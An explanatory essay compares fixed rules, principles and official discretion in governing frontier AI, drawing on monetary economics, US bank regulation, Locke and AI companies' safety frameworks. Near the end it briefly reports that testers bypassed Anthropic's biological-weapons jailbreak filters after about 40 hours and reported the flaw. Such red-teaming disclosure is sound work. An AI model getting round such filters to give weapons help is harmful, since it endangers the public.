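# Rules versus discretionary judgement in governing frontier AI development

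## Rules, principles and discretion, and who decides about frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. For each new model, someone must decide whether to train it, who may use it, when to release it, and whether to withdraw it if something goes wrong. The people responsible can settle these questions in advance by writing rules, or leave them to someone with the authority to judge each case. Lawmakers face the same choice in tax, policing and road safety, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from those fields.

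A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. The legislature fixed its content in advance, and a police officer needs only a radar gun to apply it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, a general requirement whose content the driver, and later perhaps a court, must work out when applying it. Legal writers often call a principle a "standard", but in AI policy a standard is often a detailed technical specification. Discretion is authority to choose among courses of action where no rule dictates the choice. A police officer has discretion if they may close a road in bad weather but no set depth of snow requires them to. Judgement is the reasoning the officer uses to decide.

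*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a rule and a corresponding principle for frontier AI. The rule requires developers to use a named protocol to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A developer under the rule can run the tests and know that it has complied. Under the principle, it has to decide for itself what safety requires, including whether its tests were any good, and be ready to defend its answer. Under a discretionary approach, an official could block any model that seemed to them too dangerous.

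| | Rule | Principle | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the content | Whoever writes the rule | The developer first, then whoever reviews its choice | The official or executive who holds the power |
| When | Before the case arises | When someone applies it to a case | At the moment of decision |
| How others check compliance | They compare the conduct with the text | They ask whether the conduct served the stated aim | They ask whether the person had the authority and used it properly |

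Most real requirements lie somewhere between these pure types. "Models must be safe and secure" becomes more definite if the law adds that developers must test for dangerous capabilities before release, and more so if it lists the capabilities. It becomes a full rule once the law names the testing protocol and the score that bars release. Schuett and colleagues write that specific rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. For example, another of their sample rules would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. A developer that switched to a safer method would break that rule. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which conduct would serve the goal, but they provide less certainty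 and cost more to enforce. The right level of detail can also differ between requirements and change over time.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A rule is over-inclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. For example, a law aimed at dangerous models might apply to every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation, or "compute". Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who drew on a series of expert workshops in 2023, saw good reasons for using compute as a stand-in for danger. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with ability. Regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But the law would catch a very large model with no dangerous skills, and it would miss a smaller one that acquired such skills through a more efficient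 method.

Developers can widen the gap on purpose. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist note that many people and businesses responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. They expected AI developers to become similarly creative in counting compute if strict duties depended on the figure. Participants in their workshops considered adding other criteria, such as scores on capability tests, development cost, or how widely people use the model. Toner and Fist thought the regulator would need authority to update the criteria regularly, whichever ones were used. That authority is a form of discretion, because the regulator has to decide when the existing criteria no longer fit.

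In theory, a principle avoids both errors, because whoever applies it can look directly to its purpose. But the people applying it can make errors of their own by misreading the case, favouring one company over another, or reaching different answers on similar facts. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI is over which kind of error is worse, and how far to trust the people who would judge.

### Three levels of decision

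A company's board and executives decide how far to limit their own discretion. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models. It may contain if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. These commitments are written as rules, but someone at the company still has to judge whether test results show that a model has reached the threshold, and the company can usually rewrite the commitments.

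Outsiders have begun to take an interest in this level. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that missed a date would not be breaking the law.

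Between a regulator and a company, the question is how closely the regulator specifies what the company must do. Schuett and colleagues write about this level, and most people have it in mind when they argue about "AI regulation". The EU's AI Act operates at this level, obliging providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

A legislature must also decide how much discretion to give the officials it empowers. It can list the grounds on which an official may block a model, or it can grant the power in broad terms and trust the official to use it well. Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026, none of which is law, show the range. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would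 require approval before any advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The choice between rules, principles and discretion at one level does not determine the choice at the next. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast a developer's models may grow in capability. Congress would be giving officials broad discretion, which they could use to set a precise numerical rule for companies. A bill can also mix types at a single level. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI firms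 with a government power to block unsafe models. The duty is a principle, while the power would involve a good deal of discretion unless the final text defined "unsafe" closely.

### Who holds each decision at the end of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead over other developers and are all American-owned, so US arrangements matter most. Five decisions are at stake: whether to train a model, use it inside the company, release it, restrict access to it, or halt it once it is in use.

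The company decides on training, and no federal official has to approve it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

Internal use is also the company's decision. A developer can use a new model on its own code and research before any customer sees it. The September accord adds outside auditors but gives no one a legal veto. The SAFE AI Act would change this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

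Formally, the company decides whether to release a model, but practice now differs. Under the June order, a developer may voluntarily ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is covered, in consultation with other officials and with the help of a classified benchmarking process.

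In practice, government requests now carry great weight. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The broad launch followed after Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank openly criticises the administration, but OpenAI's own announcement confirms that the company narrowed a launch because officials asked it to. Hashim and colleagues likewise remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise what the administration already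 does. A White House official has disputed that reading, telling CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Developers and the public also cannot see the full terms. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that there was no public answer on which models it covers. Tech Policy Press suggested keeping the most sensitive tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen, so that a developer would at least know whether it was under review. The NSA's threshold may well be a rule in form, but a company that cannot read it gets little of the certainty that rules are supposed to provide.

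Power to restrict access has moved in the same direction. Anthropic used to choose the early users of its most capable cybersecurity model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar consortium called Daybreak. In July, two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organisations could have the newest models. If the report is right, officials have gone further than the text of the June order, which provides only for developers and the government to collaborate in selecting trusted partners.

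A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. No federal law was written to let the government order a shutdown, although June's export controls had much the same effect on Anthropic's two models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately.

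It is uncertain how much of this could survive a court challenge. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit scheme without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that judges would quickly block an attempt to do so without either. Requests that companies accept voluntarily are harder to challenge in court, which is one reason who decides remains unsettled.

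### Why the choice is hard, and three answers to it

Frontier AI is hard to govern under each approach. The technology changes faster than legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, by which time developers may have replaced the models its drafters had in mind. Lawmakers also have less experience to draw on than they do for traffic, where they can learn from millions of journeys. In 2023 Toner and Fist thought it premature to write model testing into law because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. Some mistakes are also permanent, since a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. The speed of change and the lack of experience are reasons to avoid detailed rules, while the risk of an irreversible error makes it dangerous to rely on one person's judgement at the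 time.

Supporters of fixed rules want binding limits that outsiders can check, set before the pressure of a particular release begins. Martin and Kelly (2026) come close to this position in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, where they argue that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that independent auditors can verify. Supporters of discretion would rather choose capable people, give them real authority to approve or stop a model, and hold them responsible for their decisions. Others, including Schuett and colleagues, would start with general principles under close oversight and turn them into detailed rules as regulators learn what works.

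## The case for rules fixed in advance

Many people defend rules because they distrust the judgement of officials or executives. Economists have an argument for rules that applies even to a wise, well-informed and well-meaning decision-maker, but they were slow to find it. Fischer (1988) pointed out that until 1977 the general case for rules in monetary policy had an obvious weakness: someone with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy. They could do what a rule would have required, and also depart from it when it would give a bad result.

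Kydland and Prescott described the problem of time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The best plan made today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. People who foresee this will not act as though the plan will be followed.

One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be best off if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and people who believed it would live elsewhere. But people can predict that a sensible government will protect the houses once they are built. So they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. A law against building houses on the plain would have prevented this.

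Suppose residents would gain $10 million from living beside the river, levees would cost taxpayers $30 million, and a flood without levees would do $50 million of damage. Once the houses exist, the levees are worth building, but society ends up $20 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government had been unable to build levees, the residents would have faced the $50 million loss themselves and stayed away. Building the levees was the right decision once the houses were there, but the harm arose because everyone knew beforehand that the government would be free to build them.

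Kydland and Prescott put this formally with two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with actions x₁ and x₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public responds. By the second period x₁ has already happened, so a government with discretion chooses π₂ to satisfy

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made at the start has a further term on the left-hand side:

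(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of expected future policy on what people do now, multiplied by how much their present actions matter. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected levees on house-building. A government deciding in the second period has no reason to count the term, because the houses are already there, so discretion gives the best result only if the term is zero.

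The same reasoning applies to inflation. A government that is free to set policy each year will be tempted to reduce unemployment with a little unexpected inflation. People come to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. Governments have largely solved the problem in the case of patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors would then have less reason to invent, so the law protects them for a fixed period.

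Binding rules also have drawbacks. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps away people's homes. A strict rule against bailouts would deny those people help, even though they had done nothing reckless.

### A company at its threshold

Kydland and Prescott wrote about governments, but an AI company that promises to stop at a capability threshold is in a similar position. Suppose a developer announces that it will stop training if a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon and the company cannot yet secure the model. The company gives up little when it makes this promise, and the promise may do some good. Rivals may make the same promise, the safety team has a clear target for its safeguards, and legislators may feel less need to intervene.

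Two years later, tests show that a model has reached the threshold. The safeguards are unfinished and a rival is two months behind. The company has already had most of the benefit of its promise. If it stops, the rival will take the lead and the dangerous capability will soon exist anyway. The company's executives may sincerely believe that they would handle the model more carefully than the rival, so going ahead could look right even to a conscientious person.

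Others can anticipate that a company will move its threshold and carry on. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down. Managers who expect it will spend less on safeguards, which makes the safeguards more likely to be late. Legislators who relied on the company's promise have lost time. Much of the damage therefore happens before anyone reaches the threshold.

If nobody changed their behaviour because of the promise, the company still faces a hard choice when it reaches the threshold, but Kydland and Prescott's argument gives it no special reason to keep its word. The company may also have learned that the capability is less dangerous than it had thought. Changing the plan for that reason is sensible, although outsiders may find it hard to tell a real discovery from an excuse.

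Unlike the government in the example, companies also have competitors. A company's own policy does not bind its rivals, whereas a law against building on a flood plain applies to everyone who might build there. This favours law over voluntary promises, because a developer loses less by stopping if its rivals must stop at the same point. However, a US law would not reach every foreign developer.

### If-then commitments and the risk of being wrong

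In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies", the original if-then commitments. A developer would state which dangerous capabilities its current safeguards could not contain and which safeguards it needed before going further. It would also run tests designed to give warning before a model acquired those capabilities. If a model reached the limit of the current safeguards before the new ones were ready, the developer would pause until they were. METR also wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy, and wanted any changes to the policy to be open and unhurried. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own.

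A developer's commitment to pause if its models reached dangerous capabilities let people who disagreed about how soon that would happen agree on what to do. Those who thought such capabilities were decades away could accept the commitment because it wouldn't restrict the developer until then, and those who expected them soon would get a pause when it mattered. The developer would also choose its stopping point before it was under pressure to launch a particular model. But it could amend its own policy, so the commitment was only as binding as the developer chose to make it.

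In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years, recalls taking part in discussions about one of these policies. OpenAI's draft graded models by the risk they posed in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with "Critical" as the highest level, but did not say whether the company would release a Critical model. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be a situation in which it would want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. The chief executive still had the main say on whether a model was safe enough, and an internal group could only advise.

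The executive had a point, since one can nearly always imagine a case in which a rule gives the wrong answer. Saunders replies that people who think they are in such a case may be mistaken because they are biased, badly informed, influenced by colleagues or deliberately manipulated. He compares them with the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. The project continued even after it became clear that Germany was not close to building one. Saunders would therefore choose principles that work in many situations, including those in which the person following them is wrong. He likens this to rule consequentialism, the view in ethics that people should follow the rules that would have the best results if others in their position adopted them too.

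Saunders argues that anyone in a race should write down the conditions under which they would leave it, and have a plan for leaving. He also argues that nobody should impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. If the estimated benefits are 1.1 times the costs, a small error could mean that the costs are actually larger. Benefits of ten times the costs might be enough if the person is confident that the estimate isn't off by a factor of ten. Saunders also wants people with no money or power at stake to take part in the decision.

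Written exit conditions are rules, but "overwhelming evidence" is a principle that someone has to interpret. Saunders's argument is therefore partly a case for fixing the method of decision in advance and leaving the answer open. It also depends on his view that wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly holding back, because some failures are unrecoverable. Someone who thinks it would be just as hard to recover from an authoritarian state winning the race will be less persuaded. Saunders fears that outcome too, but is more afraid of both sides escalating and cutting corners on safety.

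His argument that decision-makers need rules because they are likely to make errors complements Kydland and Prescott's, in which even a policymaker who makes no errors does worse with discretion.

### Restraining officials as well as companies

A published threshold also makes it easier to treat companies alike. An inspector can apply the same test to each developer, and a company that suspects favouritism can compare its result with a rival's. An official with a broad power to block "unsafe" models could treat a critic more strictly than a friend, and the bias would be hard to prove.

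In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the rule of law requires a government to follow rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and plan accordingly. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* applies similar reasoning to AI and calls for a statute with public criteria for restricting a company. The think tank accepts that a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently. But the statute would give courts a clear standard to enforce.

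Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, compares the informal AI controls of summer 2026 with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval for AI, which he expects would lead to political favouritism and regulatory capture. He still prefers it to the informal controls, because the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and a vetting system created by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow appeals. After the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, by contrast, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, October 2026) argues that limits on the government's power to punish AI companies are as urgent as limits on the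 companies, partly because an unchecked power threatens protected speech.

The Center for American Progress, which is far from Cato politically, also wants any order restricting a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. People who agree on these limits on government can still disagree about how much regulation companies need. Londoño, for example, wants tight rules for the government and few for developers.

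Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants binding rules. In July 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* called for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment. The group wrote that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, and that no outside standard had prevented this.

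A month later, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) set out the procedure, which would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would have to publish the test results or model behaviour that would trigger a response, and the conditions under which it would stop development or deployment. The developer would halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. The regulator would set minimum standards and could raise them, but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. These rules would prevent a company from lowering its threshold when a model reached it.

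Named senior officials could order an immediate halt in response to dangers that the standards had not anticipated. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI describes the scheme as rules-based, but it contains a good deal of discretion. The regulator has to decide what counts as adequate, and officials have to judge, within these limits, whether there is an emergency.

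### What happened when banks got fixed triggers

US bank supervision is an example of a legislature replacing discretion with numerical triggers. In the 1980s regulators had wide discretion over troubled banks and savings and loan institutions, which mainly made home loans. Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 banks and 1,295 savings and loans closed or needed financial help. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve Offices of Inspector General, 2011) puts the cost at $197.6 billion and notes that industry analysts often blamed excessive leniency by regulators, among other causes.

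Regulators are tempted to be lenient with troubled banks for reasons similar to those in the flood plain example. Closing a bank causes a definite loss today, while waiting leaves some hope of recovery. But a bank with almost no capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, has good reason to gamble, because its owners keep any winnings and the deposit insurance fund pays if the bet fails. Banks that expect leniency also have less reason to be careful in the first place. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists this kind of regulation as one of three areas of economic policy where time inconsistency matters most.

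In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were having trouble meeting capital requirements. GAO's *Bank Supervision* concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the cases, and that banks were more likely to improve when they did. The Treasury, however, reported the same year that it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether regulators had delayed inappropriately.

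GAO proposed "tripwires" that would force regulators to act. Unsafe practices would set off the earliest ones, before a bank's capital began to fall. Regulators objected that they could not measure everything they examined, especially the quality of management, and that they needed to consider each bank's circumstances. The law Congress passed in 1991 had two parts. Section 38, known as "prompt corrective action", used capital triggers. A bank became undercapitalised if its capital fell below 8% of its risk-weighted assets, or if it failed either of two other capital tests. It then had to submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth and dividends were limited. The restrictions tightened below 6%. If the bank's tangible equity, a narrower measure of capital, fell to 2% of total assets, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

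Section 39 covered matters such as management and the quality of loans. Congress originally required it to include numerical standards too, but dropped that requirement in 1994, and regulators issued flexible guidelines instead. When the 2007 financial crisis began, section 38 therefore had firm triggers but section 39 did not. The Offices of Inspector General found that regulators generally applied section 38 as the law required. Regulators rarely used section 39, preferring other powers that they considered more flexible and just as effective. The inspectors also concluded that section 38 had limited leniency and helped stop failing banks from taking risky bets to try to recover.

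The triggers did much less for the insurance fund. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covered January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks fell below the capital thresholds. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without tripping a trigger. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the triggers seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

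A comparison of failed banks may miss part of the benefit. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) told GAO that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Kydland and Prescott thought rules could affect expectations in this way. The extra capital may have kept some banks out of trouble, though GAO did not estimate how many.

### The objection that triggers come too late

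Critics mainly fault the capital triggers for responding to damage already done. Loans go bad before a bank records the losses, so capital falls late. At the end of 2007, 3.18% of assets at banks that later failed were in non-performing loans or repossessed property, compared with 1% at healthy banks. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the banks that tripped a trigger and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

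The triggers were late, but regulators often were too, even though they had noticed the problems and were free to act sooner. This weakens the argument supporters of discretion could make that an attentive regulator would have acted earlier. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, with a median of 631 days between listing and collapse. But in a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days. Regulators did better later in the crisis, when that share fell to about 22%.

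GAO therefore recommended that regulators consider additional, earlier triggers. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system and only one made abolishing it their first choice. GAO also found that surviving credit unions were more likely to have faced trigger-based action before their capital fell very low. That fits the case for acting early, although the survivors may have been healthier to begin with.

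AI developers could face the same delay. A test that detects a dangerous skill only once a model has it leaves little time to prepare, and a company may have used a model internally for months before a pre-release check. ARI would therefore apply its standards to internal use. It would also require quarterly reports on how far companies have automated their own AI research, with an extra report within four business days of any major change.

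Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. For banks, GAO could estimate how well early warnings would have worked. It used a statistical model with data from early 2008 to estimate the chance of failure within a year, which was about 3% for healthy banks and about 20% for banks that went on to fail without tripping a capital trigger. AI regulators have no record of catastrophes comparable to the hundreds of bank failures GAO could learn from, so they would have to choose their early triggers largely by judgement, and a cautious choice would sometimes halt a harmless AI model.

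## The case for empowered decision-makers

An early trigger that halts a harmless AI model fails in a way Aristotle described in the fourth century BC. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms even where no general statement is always correct, so they settle for what is right in most cases, knowing it will be wrong in some. Aristotle blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker. Human affairs vary too much for any general statement to fit them all, so better drafting would not remove the problem.

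Aristotle's remedy was equity, which corrects the law where its generality makes it fail. He thought that whoever judges an exceptional case should decide as the lawmaker would if present, and as the law would have provided if the lawmaker had thought of the case. He compared such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

Equity leaves a judge less freedom than this may suggest, because the judge must serve the lawmaker's purpose. Aristotle also expected an equitable person to accept less than their due even with the law on their side. An AI company that excused itself from its own safety threshold would be taking more than its due. An executive who held back a model that had passed every required test, because the tests had missed a danger, would be much closer to Aristotle's equitable person.

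John Locke went further in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defended "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's direction "and sometimes even against it". He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything and that an assembly is usually too large to act quickly. He also argued that strict enforcement can do harm. If a house is on fire, pulling down an innocent neighbour's house may save the rest of the street, although the law would normally forbid it. Where the law was silent, the ruler could act until the legislature could meet and deal with the matter.

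Locke also saw the danger of prerogative, and repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes had always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties. People let a good ruler go beyond the law because they like the results, and a worse successor then claims the same power as a right. On the question of who would judge whether a ruler was using prerogative properly, Locke wrote that there could be "no judge on earth" between a ruler and a legislature that met only when the ruler called it. The people could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance.

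### Emergencies and slow legislatures

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2009) developed a modern version of Locke's point about slow assemblies. They compared the US government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They took the claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party.

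Before a crisis, Congress lacks the information and the motive to prepare. Few legislators oppose an emergency law or fight to get it onto a crowded agenda, because nobody knows who would gain or lose from it. Posner and Vermeule thought Congress would lack the motive even if lawmakers could foresee every emergency perfectly. Once the crisis begins, Congress has a motive to act, but its size and procedures make it too slow to manage the response. Courts are even slower; after the September 11 attacks, the Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of a case about the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004.

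Officials therefore act first, under whatever old law they can find. In September 2008 they rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that authorised loans but not the purchase of private companies. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in exchange for a 79.9% stake, according to *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of a later book by Posner and Vermeule. The Treasury then asked Congress for some $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with no review by the courts. The House rejected the plan and the stock market plunged. Congress soon passed a version that kept the core of the request but released the money in stages and added some oversight. According to Posner and Vermeule, Congress usually grants the executive most, but not all, of what it asks for.

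June's export controls on Anthropic's models fit this pattern, since Congress had passed no law for restricting a dangerous model. An official who needed a new statute before responding to an AI emergency would probably act too late. But developers plan large training runs months ahead, so this is a weaker argument for giving officials discretion over whether a run should begin.

It is also mainly an account of what governments do. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Posner and Vermeule also argued that law should not constrain the president, because political checks are enough to prevent the worst abuses. A review in The American Conservative separated this from their claim that law does not constrain presidents, and found their case for the latter powerful. In 2007, Aziz Huq of the Brennan Center had already criticised an earlier version of their position, which held that courts are more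 likely to make mistakes in a crisis than at other times, but the executive is not. Huq doubted that a model of rational actors could capture how people behave in a real emergency.

The financial rescue had critics. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Philip Wallach called the government's approach "adhocracy" because officials persistently failed to define clear principles for it. He found this understandable in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve was scrambling to keep the investment bank Bear Stearns from collapsing. But he did not think a few successful improvisations excused everything the government did afterwards.

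### Karnofsky on commitments and goals

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the original if-then commitments in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He then led work on a new version of its safety framework, which dropped the implied promise to pause even if rivals did not. He defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if its author predicted the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but harder to do the right thing if the author guessed badly. Someone unsure what will matter in two years should therefore be wary of making rigid promises about it.

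A bad commitment can misdirect the people who care most about safety, since they often do the work of complying with it. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's emphasis on preventing the theft of model weights led it to neglect many small, dull improvements to its general security. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. And if a measure places a heavy burden on a company for a modest gain in safety, people may turn against safety policies altogether. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", because he thinks more demanding policies would provoke a backlash in the current political climate.

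He also doubts that a company can choose the right point to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make certain weapons. More than nine months later, after work that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertain state the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to be in it for a long time. A company that paused there would struggle to persuade others of the danger, and he thinks its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that pausing while rivals continued could someday be right, but says the decision would depend on the evidence and politics of the time, which he cannot specify in advance.

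Karnofsky still wants companies to set public goals, provided they are ambitious but achievable. His main example is Anthropic's effort to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products and keep the filters cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved as much without a published policy, though he is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort.

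Staff responded differently to a goal that seemed out of reach. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models reached certain capabilities, which its leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this without something like a long pause. The earlier urgency disappeared, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the threshold. He compares the situation to running a 5K, where a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

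The comparison rests largely on one insider's account of one company. People who replied to the post disagreed about how well the filters worked. One estimated that it would take about ten hours to get past any model's defences. A member of a team that had tested Anthropic's filters replied that the published example concerned a chemical weapon, which the protections did not then cover. The team later got past the biological filters after about 40 hours of work and reported the flaw so that it could be fixed. Forty hours would not deter a determined attacker, although another reader noted that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to catch.

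### What it takes to be empowered

People who are supposed to use their judgement need the authority to act on it. The internal group that Saunders described at OpenAI could only advise. Under Anthropic's new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on deployment, although the chief executive is also responsible for running the business. A reader of Karnofsky's post noticed that the company's risk reports must weigh risks against benefits, but that the policy does not require these two people to follow the result.

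Decision-makers also need information. The ruler in Locke's example could see the fire, but an executive deciding whether to release a model depends on tests that other people designed and ran. Karnofsky says Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in many decisions across the company and meets regularly with people from different departments. A government official starts with much less information, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

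Someone who first sees the test results just before a launch has little time to question them. The June executive order offers officials at most 30 days with a model. Anthropic had far longer to study the weapons risk and still could not determine how large it was. An official with 30 days will often have to decide without knowing how large a risk is, so it matters whether they can extend the review.

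Finally, decision-makers need protection from reprisal. Archibald Cox had broad authority as the Watergate special prosecutor, but President Nixon had him dismissed in 1973 for pursuing the White House tapes. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2007) discusses giving an agency some independence by limiting a president's power to remove its officials. An AI company could similarly require its board's consent to dismiss the person responsible for safety.

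### The freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky admits that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing." Anthropic's new policy requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but does not ensure that either is good. He also accepts that vague policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, in which people who want to launch a model persuade themselves that it is safe.

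Several readers objected that a company is not committed to anything if it can change its commitments whenever it likes. One imagined a website that promised never to share users' private messages with third parties, then changed its privacy policy and shared them. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could hardly revise its policy at any time, since the revision had taken a year of hard work. That much work might prevent a hasty change, but Anthropic still made this one once its leaders had come to favour it.

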